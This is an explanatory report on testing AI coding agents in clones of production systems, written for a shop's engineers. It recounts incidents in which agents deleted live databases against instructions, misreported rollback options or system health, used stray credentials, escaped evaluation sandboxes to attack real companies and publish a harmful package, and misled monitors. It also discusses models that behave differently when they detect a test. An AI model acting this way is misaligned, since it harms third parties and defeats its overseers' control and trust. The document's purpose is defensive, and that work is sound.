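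Mazhar and colleagues also ran the tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the real services. In five of the projects, a total of 100 tests gave different results, and 96 of those passed on the emulator but failed on the real service. However, 79 of the 100 came from a single project, and correcting seven operations would have fixed 75 of them. In three of the five affected projects, fewer than 10% of the tests that used cloud services gave different results. The risk therefore depends heavily on which operations a program uses.

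The study didn't examine speed or behaviour during failures. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), which compares two ways of running a banking system, notes that Moto imitates AWS's interfaces but not their delays or request limits. It therefore uses the measured speeds to compare the two ways of running the system and doesn't treat them as AWS speeds.

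For the shop, a second cloud account is usually a better choice, and the calls themselves can cost very little. One project that Mazhar and colleagues tested makes more than 120,000 calls to Azure's storage services each time its tests run, and 500 runs cost $74.50, or about 15 cents each. Mazhar and colleagues also built a tool that combines the two methods by using the real service only for tests that call operations known to differ.

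### Imitation by a language model

Zhang's system, MIRAGE, has a language model answer each request as it arrives. The model uses whatever evidence is available about the service and up to 20 earlier exchanges, so its replies can reflect, for example, that a customer has already put an item in the basket. It can work out a reply from the service's rules, so it doesn't need a recording of the exact request.

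The results depended mostly on what the model could read. With the service's source code, it returned the right values in 93% of scenarios. With only the code of the calling program and a summary of past traffic, it did so in 18%. Adding one example reply for each type of request raised this to 40%. More capable models didn't help much. Of 90 scenarios that the original model failed without the source code, two stronger models together solved only 11.

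The shop can already clone its own services, but it doesn't have the source code of the payment provider or the delivery company, so the 18% and 40% figures are closer to its situation. It might do somewhat better than that, because large providers publish detailed documentation, which Zhang's tests didn't give the model.

Each reply from the model takes about 1.5 to 3 seconds, and a full set of tests costs $0.16 to $0.82 per imitated service. The errors can be hard to spot. Even when it had the source code, the model sometimes gave the wrong lifetime for a payment token or made a rounding error of a fraction of a cent in a currency conversion. A plausible wrong reply is more dangerous than an error message, because the agent may change correct code to match it.

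### Reading from the live service

The clone could also query the real service with a read-only key. The agent could then look up which pickup addresses the delivery company has on file, information that none of the substitutes can provide. But it couldn't test a booking, a charge or a refund.

The live service also keeps changing after the copy is made, but the clone does not change with it. If the team cloned the database at noon and a customer cancelled an order at one, the clone still lists the order as paid while the payment provider reports a refund, and the agent may mistake the difference for a bug. Even reading from the live service can have side effects. For example, fetching a message can mark it as read, so a support employee may overlook it. The agent's requests also count towards the same limit as requests from the real checkout, which could exceed that limit during a sale.

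### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose someone leaves a live payment key in the clone. At 14:05 the agent places a test order with Maria Keller's saved card, and the provider charges her €60. The agent then rolls the clone back to 14:00. The order disappears from the clone's database, but the charge remains at the provider and on Maria's bank statement.

The rollback has also erased the clone's own record of the charge. Nobody at the shop knows to refund it, and if the agent repeats the test, it may charge Maria again. The team should therefore route everything the clone sends through a program outside the clone, which keeps a log that a rollback can't change. The same mismatch occurs in a provider's test mode, because the test environment keeps payments that the clone's database no longer contains. No real money moves, but the mismatch can still confuse the agent.

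Once the clone has sent something to an outside service, the shop can only try to offset it with a new action, called a compensating action. A refund returns Maria's €60, but both transactions stay on record, and she may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. If she disputes the charge with her bank before the shop notices, Stripe takes the amount and a dispute fee from the shop. It keeps the fee even if the shop wins. The shop can cancel a delivery booking fairly easily until the van sets off. It can ask another company to delete personal data that the clone has sent, but it can't ensure that the company does.

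A mistaken email is especially hard to undo because the message is already on the recipient's mail server. On 17 June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max sent part of its mailing list a message with the subject "Integration Test Email #1". Next TV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern* quotes its whole text, "This template is used by integration tests only." According to the Washington Examiner, the company apologised on Twitter about an hour later and attributed the mistake to an intern. KSAT's *yes it was the intern* (2021) reports that some recipients suspected an advertising campaign. The company didn't explain how the test reached real subscribers, so we don't know which safeguard was missing. An apology was enough because the message was harmless. If the shop's clone sent thousands of customers an email saying that their orders had shipped from the wrong warehouse,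 the shop would have to send all of them a correction, and some would phone before it arrived.

A better approach is to hold back the irreversible step. Many payment providers let a shop reserve an amount on a card and collect it later, and the shop can cancel the reservation before collecting. The clone's workers can deliver every email to a mailbox inside the clone, where the agent can read the finished text and nobody else receives it.

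Masking customers' email addresses adds protection only if the replacements can't receive mail. An invented address at a real email provider may belong to someone. Addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for documentation, are safer for the public. But if the clone sends thousands of messages to them through the live email service, the failed deliveries may damage the shop's reputation with email providers, which may then send its real order confirmations to spam.

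## When an agent in the copy reaches real systems

A live payment key left in the clone can let a test reach a real customer. Since 2025, agents have damaged real systems in other ways. One agent had no separate test system to work on. Others found a production password, mistakenly gave a tool the production system's address, or had an internet connection their operators didn't know about.

### Replit and the missing test database

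Replit is a service where people build and run web applications by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application around a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, as Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025). According to Lemkin, it also told him that he couldn't roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

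Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that such a deletion should never be possible. The company started automatically giving applications separate development and production databases. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes but not make them.

The freeze failed because it was stated only in the conversation and nothing in the database enforced it. The agent was also experimenting on the same tables that the finished application used. With separate test and production databases, a careless deletion normally destroys only test data, provided the agent cannot access the production database.

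### PocketOS and the leftover token

PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments, did have a staging environment. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task there. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

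1. The agent found that some login details in staging didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at the company's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a password that programs use, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.

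The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading this as a confession, because a language model can produce an apology without understanding what it did. The guess is a plausible cause of the deletion, but the agent's later account is weak evidence for it.

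Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups with the volume, so they seemed to have been lost too. The newest other backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying through Stripe but had no account in the restored database. A rollback in a clone causes the same mismatch, but without affecting real customers.

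#### What Railway and Crane disagree about

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. A project token could have confined the agent to staging if PocketOS had kept staging in a separate project or limited the token to that environment. But PocketOS only needed a token that could manage web addresses, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one limited to that.

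The accounts of the recovery also differ. Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Crane reaching its chief executive, and that Crane confirmed this. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, gives Railway's explanation for the delay, which was that a support engineer thought someone else was already handling the request. Chandler also says PocketOS had to use the three-month-old backup and still had gaps in its data, which matches Crane's first post but not his later statement. Tom's Hardware reports that the data apparently came back in full, which is probably right.

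Railway could do this because it also keeps disaster backups at another site. It has since changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, a delay its dashboard already had. Crane also blamed Cursor, which advertised protection against destructive commands. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reports no answer from either.

Other Railway customers have been less lucky. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a post on Railway's support forum, a user describes asking an agent to set up a new service alongside a live application. The agent created a database for the service but entered the production database's address in the service's settings, and the service overwrote the production data. The user's plan didn't include backups, and Railway replied automatically that it doesn't restore data after actions of this kind. Another user, in *accidental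 DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, cited the PocketOS rescue after deleting the contents of a database. A reply called the two cases very different. Delayed deletion keeps a deleted disk available for two days, but it doesn't preserve data deleted from a disk that is still in use.

### Production as a disposable database

Prisma is a tool programmers use to change the structure of a database from code. To plan a change, versions before Prisma 8 replay all earlier changes in a shadow database, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* defines as a second, temporary database. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because it should never contain anything of value. If someone enters the address of a real database in the shadow setting, Prisma empties that one instead.

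On 28 July 2026, an agent wiped the live database of a personal website. The developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the database and let it repair the structure on its own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* quotes the developer's Reddit post, which says that the agent wiped the database within ten minutes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a more detailed Russian report, says that the agent reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and likes, nearly 130 entries about software tools, and 21 sets of comparison settings. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an outdated list of changes that was missing two tables, so those two disappeared completely. The agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Most of the lost content was recovered from backups and other sources.

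Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. Wisp, which sells blogging software, described the same error in its own systems on 10 July, and that earlier case suggests another explanation. According to Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the agent was working in a throwaway copy of the company's code. A settings file there contained production credentials with full rights, left over from an old debugging session, and the agent picked them up automatically.

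Wisp found the agent's transcript on the developer's computer. Just before the destructive command, the agent had written "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes". Afterwards it reported that production was healthy. 72 seconds after the command, a returning user was given a new account because the old one was no longer in the database. Wisp's article also advertises its product, but the transcript and the new account's timestamp are independent and consistent with each other.

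This agent knew it was connected to production but was wrong about what the command would do. Warning it to be careful with the live database would have made little difference, because it thought it was being careful. With a read-only database account, the command would have failed with an error instead of causing the disaster. The agent in the July case needed write access to repair the database's structure, so it should have had a branch to work on.

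People make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes personally running the command and losing every table. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim reports the same error with a database of 37 tables. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published by the company that makes Prisma, accordingly blames the tools more than the agents. Madden points out that when an older tool stops at a warning, its error message often names the option that skips it, and an agent trying to make the command succeed will then use that option.

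Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no reset command. Each set of changes also specifies the exact database version it starts from, and Prisma won't apply it to any other. These protect better than a warning, but Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a program that has the production password from connecting directly.

PostgreSQL stores user accounts and passwords in the same files as the data, so the shop's branches, which are made from the disk blocks, accept the same passwords as production. If the agent enters the production database's address by mistake, the login works. The team should therefore change the passwords on every new branch and set the production database to accept connections only from the production network.

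### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

In the cases so far, the agent had a credential for the system it damaged, but Anthropic's models reached systems they had been given no credentials for. Anthropic measures how well new models can hack by having them break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The models run without some of the safeguards used in the released versions, because Anthropic wants to know what they are capable of.

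In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents this search found. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the test environments. Anthropic's later, longer assessment added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

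| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Entered another organisation's machine, changed settings and read one person's details | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the invented one | Took login details and customer data; in one run it also deleted a user's account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
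| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan for reaching the flag involved a public library of Python software | Published a harmful package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |

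Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

In three of the four incidents, the model was stuck or its task had become impossible. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up, found that it couldn't, and tried seven more times. An agent in a clone could easily end up in the same situation. If the stand-in for the delivery company crashes, the shop's agent still has a booking to test and may look for another way to make it.

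#### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. On this view, the models had attacked real companies mainly because someone had told them that nothing real was within reach, although Anthropic did criticise how far Mythos 5 had gone. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to weak security and to two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. It also says that the company should not have used what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

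The main evidence for bias comes from an experiment with Mythos 5. Anthropic took the command results that the model received during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The fresh copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It did not address whether another 27% were real, and it described the remaining 72% as part of the simulation. For example, when security scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

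The internal research model tried to find out whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from this period as pointing to a real network, compared with 66% for a separate copy of the model.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. When extra signs of a real network were added just before the model settled on its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays.

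By contrast, Opus 4.7 described the company as real in its reasoning but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further proof that the business existed barely changed how often the model went on to access the site (67% of replays, compared with 69% before). A notice on the site forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and an instruction from the operator lowered it to zero.

The July account described it as somewhat encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three it covered, had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original outcome therefore seems to have been partly luck, although the model might have stopped later in some of the other replays.

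It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the internet was a simulation. Its answers to follow-up questions contradicted one another, and it acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when Anthropic told it that the operators wouldn't read the answer. Measurements of its internal activity suggested possible unexpressed doubts, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. An operator should distrust a model's statement that "this is only a simulation" whether or not the model is sincere.

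#### How often newer models do this

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so 31% of the time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so 33% of the time.

These rates don't predict how often an agent would attack a real system from the shop's clone. The test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The two newer models also took harmful actions only after saying, correctly in this test, that the environment was simulated. Comparing the models is more informative than any single percentage, although Anthropic warns that even their ranking depends on details of the test.

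A second test is closer to the work in the shop. Its tasks covered software engineering, data engineering, machine learning and running live systems, and an agent couldn't complete them without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Newer models are improving at this, but 15% is far too high for a team to rely on the model to stay in its sandbox, especially if the team runs 20 agents at once.

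### Why telling the agent it is in a copy protects nothing

Writing "you are working on a copy" in the agent's instructions doesn't close a network connection or cancel a password, so a clone that could already reach production still can.

Telling an agent that it is in a copy can also make matters worse. Anthropic's models had read that they had no internet access, so when they reached the internet, they could easily assume it was part of the exercise. An agent that has read that it is in a copy can mistake a live payment page for part of the copy in the same way. It will also try riskier things there, because copies are meant for trying risky things.

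The more closely a clone resembles production, the harder it is for an agent to notice that it has reached a real system. The shop's clone contains real product names, years of orders and, unless the team has masked them, real customers. It may even use production's host names. These details would warn an agent in an empty sandbox, but an agent in a clone should expect to see them.

The sentence "You are working on a copy" may also be true of only part of the system. The shop's agent could be working on a copied database and checkout while the checkout still has a live key for the email sender. The sentence is then true of everything except the email sender, which is the part that can do harm.

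Correct information wouldn't solve the problem either. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistake in the network settings can't explain the actions.

Clear instructions help somewhat. Anthropic now recommends phrasing limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. It also recommends listing what the agent may and may not touch. In its replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the permitted systems made the model stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. An agent may work on the warehouse task for hundreds of turns, so an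 instruction at the start is useful but doesn't reliably keep it within its limits.

It also helps to give the agent an acceptable way to give up. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The shop's instructions should tell the agent to stop and report if a stand-in fails or a password doesn't work, since the trouble in the PocketOS case began with a mismatched password.

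### Closing the routes out of the shop's clone

The shop should run its clones in a separate cloud account that has no rights in the production account. Then even an agent with full control of the clones' account can't delete the production database through the cloud provider. A job in the production account should make the data snapshot and share it with the clones' account. If the clones' account fetches the data itself, it needs a credential for production, which the agent may find.

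When the team replaces a copied server's passwords, the new ones should grant only narrow access and expire when the copy does. Searching the disk for old passwords is worthwhile but will miss some, for example in an old script or a log, so production should also refuse logins from the copy's network.

Where the agent's own program runs matters just as much. Even if the clone is clean, an agent that connects to it from an engineer's laptop may be able to read every file on the laptop. The token in the PocketOS case was in an unrelated file, and the password in the Wisp case was in a forgotten one. The agent should run inside the separate environment or on a machine that has no other credentials. Anthropic also keeps the key for the model's API outside the environment so the agent can't take it.

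The network around the clone should block all outbound connections except those on a short list. Anthropic's guidance for its test partners permits only the connection to the model. The shop's agent also needs connections to other systems, such as the stand-in services and an internal store of approved software packages. Without that store, the first failed installation would stop the work, and an engineer might allow access to the whole internet to restart it.

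A network rule can't replace narrow credentials. A rule that allows Stripe's test payments may also allow live ones, because only the API key distinguishes them. PocketOS's agent had a legitimate reason to connect to Railway, which hosted both staging and production, so a network rule would probably have allowed its deletion request. But narrow credentials would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the models found their own way into systems for which they had no credentials at first. A closed network would have prevented those incidents, and Anthropic believes so too.

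**Backups beyond the agent's reach.** At least one set of production backups should be in a third account, under credentials that neither the agent nor the production servers have. That account should also block everyone from deleting a backup before a fixed date. If the shop makes only a nightly backup, a deletion at six in the evening loses a whole day of orders. Continuously copying PostgreSQL's write-ahead log to the same account reduces the loss to minutes or less. The team has to practise restoring these backups, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

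Neither a rollback nor a restored backup can undo a charge, an email or a data leak, so backups are no substitute for restricting the agent's network access.

Irregular and Anthropic both believed the test environments were closed. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape beforehand under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The shop can start with a simpler check. Before each run, a script in the clone tries to connect to the production database, the live email sender and an ordinary public website. If any connection succeeds, the agent doesn't start.

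**A second program can monitor the agent's actions** and stop it if it leaves the permitted systems. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The shop's monitor should therefore check the agent's commands and network traffic without reading the agent's explanations. It should also have an accurate list of the shop's real addresses so that it can tell real systems from copies.

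## What a successful test on a copy does and does not show

Suppose the shop has closed off its clone's network and the agent reports that the warehouse change works. The agent's script adds the column, fills it in for old orders, makes it required and builds the index, and the new checkout takes test orders without an error. Before anyone runs the script in production, the team needs to know whether the change really works on the clone, whether the clone matches production in the ways that matter, and whether production has changed since the team made the clone.

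The agent can be wrong even about whether its change worked on the clone. If the workers can't choose a warehouse for three old orders with no postcode, PostgreSQL will let the agent make the warehouse column required once those orders are deleted, just as it would if they had been assigned a warehouse. A reviewer should run the script on a second clone and compare the number of orders and their total value before and after.

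Fidelity, the match between clone and production, depends on the task. A branch of last night's database works well for checking whether an old order breaks the new rule, but poorly for estimating how long customers will wait during the index build, because no customers are using it. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a framework for judging tests of AI systems, requires separate evidence for each property that a conclusion depends on, so realistic data, for example, can't make up for unrealistic timing.

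The team can measure how closely a clone matches production by repeating a change whose outcome it already knows. If last month's index build took nine minutes in production but takes four on a clone taken the night before the build, the clone's timings for this kind of work are about half what they should be. If a clone doesn't reproduce a past incident, it probably lacks something that contributed to it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) recommends keeping enough evidence to distinguish an agent's failure from a real constraint that the test environment left out. Without that evidence, the team may blame the agent for a fault in the clone and leave the clone uncorrected.

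### How long a clone stays current

In a simple model, relevant changes reach production independently at an average rate *r*. The probability that none has arrived since the team made the clone is then e^(−*rt*), where *t* is the clone's age. To derive this, divide *t* into *n* short intervals. The probability of no change in any one interval is about 1 − *rt*/*n*, so the probability of no change in all of them is about (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*rt*) as *n* grows.

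If relevant changes to production happen once a week on average, a four-hour-old clone has about a 98% chance of still being current, and a two-week-old clone has about a 14% chance. For a 95% chance, the clone has to be less than nine hours old.

The chance depends on the clone's age when the script runs in production. If the agent finishes in four hours but the reviewer approves the script three days later, the chance falls to 64%. A Terraform plan that waits for approval goes out of date in the same way. The simplest remedy is to test the approved script on a fresh clone shortly before running it in production.

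The model assumes that changes happen independently at a constant average rate, and that any relevant change makes the clone outdated. Real changes cluster. If the shop's one change a week always comes during its 40 working hours, a clone made on Tuesday morning has about a 90% chance of still being current four hours later, while one made on Saturday night will probably still be current on Sunday. A faulty release also tends to be followed by a fix an hour later.

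Deciding which changes are relevant is harder. Another thousand ordinary orders don't affect the script, but the first order from a partner shop that leaves the postcode empty does. *r* is the sum of the rates of each kind of relevant change. With one code release, two settings changes and one new kind of data a week, *r* is four, and the four-hour-old clone is current 91% of the time.

Copies can get much older than this in practice. Salesforce's *Sandboxes* (2025) describes four types of test copy, each with a minimum time between refreshes from production. The table's last column applies the model to a copy as old as that minimum, again assuming one relevant change a week.

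| Type of copy | Contents | Refresh interval | Chance that it is still current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Configuration only | 1 day | 87% |
| Developer Pro | Configuration only, with more storage | 1 day | 87% |
| Partial Copy | Configuration and a sample of the data | 5 days | 49% |
| Full | Configuration and all the data | 29 days | Under 2% |

Salesforce's *Sandbox Pricing* gives the same intervals. Later changes in production don't reach the copy, and only the Full type supports load tests, so customers have to run load tests on the type of copy that may be oldest. Even if a customer refreshes a Full copy as often as Salesforce allows, it is current only 24% of the time, averaged over the 29 days. Salesforce acknowledges that the long interval makes Full copies hard to use for development, and its *What is a Sandbox Environment?* advises regular refreshes to keep tests reliable.

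A Developer copy can be only a day old, but it starts without customer records, so a test there can't show whether old records break a new rule. The shop can have a copy that is both fresh and complete, because it can replace a database branch in minutes.

### The index build on an idle clone

Even a clone made a minute ago usually lacks production's load. For example, an ordinary index build locks the table so that new orders are blocked but reads are still allowed. No orders arrive on an idle clone, so the agent sees the build succeed without delaying anything.

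Suppose the build reads the 200 GB table at 500 MB a second, which takes nearly seven minutes. During a sale with 40 orders a second, about 16,000 orders would arrive in that time. The shop would fail much sooner, because each waiting order holds a database connection and PostgreSQL accepts 100 by default. The checkout would use them up in two and a half seconds, and then pages that only read from the database would stop working too.

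The slower build, which lets orders through, can also behave differently in production. It scans the table twice and has to wait for certain transactions that are already running. An idle clone has none, but in production a long sales report can delay the build until the report finishes. If an engineer cancels the build, an unusable index remains, and PostgreSQL may keep updating it with every new order until someone removes it.

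Making the column required fails if even one order has no warehouse. No order arrives on the clone between the step that fills in the column and the step that makes it required, but in production the phone import may add one without a warehouse during that time. Programs can also deadlock. If a worker has locked order 5 and needs to lock order 9, while a customer's request has locked order 9 and needs to lock order 5, neither can continue until PostgreSQL cancels one of them. A test that runs one program at a time will never produce this deadlock.

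An operation can take more or less time on a clone than in production. The first run may be slower because a new clone has little data in memory, and many cloud disks fetch a snapshot's blocks only when a program first reads them. A second run may be faster than in production because much of the data is already in memory and no customer queries are competing for that space. The agent should report both times.

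The clone probably doesn't include a replica either. Suppose the order history page in production reads from one. Filling in the warehouses writes 300 GB to the database's log at 150 MB a second, but the replica can apply only 100 MB a second. When the update finishes after 33 minutes, the replica is 11 minutes behind, so a customer who has just paid can't find the order and may place it again.

A team can't estimate response time at full load by testing at half the load and doubling the result. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and a single server, a request takes 1/(*μ* − *λ*) seconds on average, where *μ* is the number of requests the server can handle per second and *λ* is the number that arrive per second. If the server can handle 50 requests per second, the average request takes 40 milliseconds when 25 arrive per second and 500 milliseconds when 48 do.

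A script that places ten test orders a second during the index build and records how long each takes will detect the blocking almost immediately.

### Replayed and mirrored traffic

Artificial orders are less varied than real ones, so the team can record an hour of real requests and replay them on the clone, at double speed if it wants to imitate a sale. It can also mirror live traffic by sending the clone a copy of each request as it arrives and discarding the clone's reply. Replay lets the team compare two versions of a script under the same requests, while mirroring tests the clone against whatever customers are doing at that moment.

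The clone's data has to match the traffic. If the snapshot is from noon, the replay should start with the requests from noon, so that the customers' baskets and accounts exist. Even then, the data and the traffic will match less well as the replay runs. Once the order numbers differ, a recorded cancellation may cancel somebody else's order. Login sessions expire, and the stand-in for the payment provider may decline a card that the real one accepted.

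When a real shop slows down, some customers reload the page and others leave, but a replay keeps sending the same recorded requests however the clone responds. The recorded orders, like the recorded replies from the delivery company, include no shipments from the second warehouse. Recorded requests also contain real names and addresses, so replaying them on a masked clone undoes some of the masking.

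*Testing Agentic Service Systems* describes shadow mode, a related method for testing the agent itself, in which the agent reads live data but takes consequential actions only in a simulation. This can reveal conditions that the test environment lacks, such as temporary maintenance or staff overriding a decision. The shop's agent could read the live queue through a restricted login and propose worker settings every hour, and engineers could compare these with their own. They still wouldn't learn how the live shop would have responded to the agent's settings.

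### A hundred clean runs

Deadlocks and similar faults appear only occasionally, so one clean run is weak evidence against them. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, all *n* runs succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%.

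The team needs 300 clean runs to get the limit down to 1%, and 3,000 to get it down to 0.1%. One failure in 100 runs raises the limit to about 4.7%. If the agent then corrects its script, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different script.

Whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the team takes the risk. It may be acceptable for a single change with a tested rollback. For an agent that makes 20 changes a week, it would mean an average of one failure about every 12 days.

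The rule holds only for the conditions of the runs. If the team runs one script 100 times on copies of the same snapshot, every run has the same orders and little varies except the timing. As a test of whether unusual orders break the script, those runs are closer to one run than to 100. The ordinary index build could succeed 3,000 times on an idle clone even though it blocks customers in production. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking the number of runs for coverage, since more runs of badly chosen scenarios only repeat the same bias. The team learns more if it varies the snapshot, the load and the order in which programs start.

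The team can also repeat the agent's whole task on fresh clones. A language model doesn't take the same steps every time, so these runs differ more. If the agent completes 100 of them without a harmful command, the rule gives an upper limit on how often it does harm on this task in a clone. That limit applies to production only if the agent behaves the same way there.

### Whether an agent behaves differently in a test

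Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge which records came from tests, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work.

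Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted, provided it answers honestly. The scores don't show whether the model acts on what it detects.

An agent may recognize that it is being tested without saying so, so its silence is not reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the internal activity of six open models differed between tests and ordinary conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it had noticed the test. These models were fairly small and were answering questions rather than working as agents. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured.

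A clone can contain many clues that it is not the real system. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that looked after a simulated crew's habitat. The agents noticed initial equipment readings of zero, timestamps that counted from zero, placeholder names, and a clock that gave the same time twice. After the researchers fixed these faults, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, though they may still have suspected one. The shop's clone could have similar faults, such as a clock stuck at the time of the snapshot or customer addresses that are all on Test Street.

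Fixing such details may not be enough. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in scenarios designed to tempt agents into misbehaving, agents' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the setting was. An agent working in the shop's clone should therefore be less likely to suspect a test, because the warehouse change is a real job.

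The evidence is mixed on how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective did. Correct and incorrect statements of the objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

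Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, seems to cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempts it to cheat. Adding one line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose share fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and tested the line in one environment.

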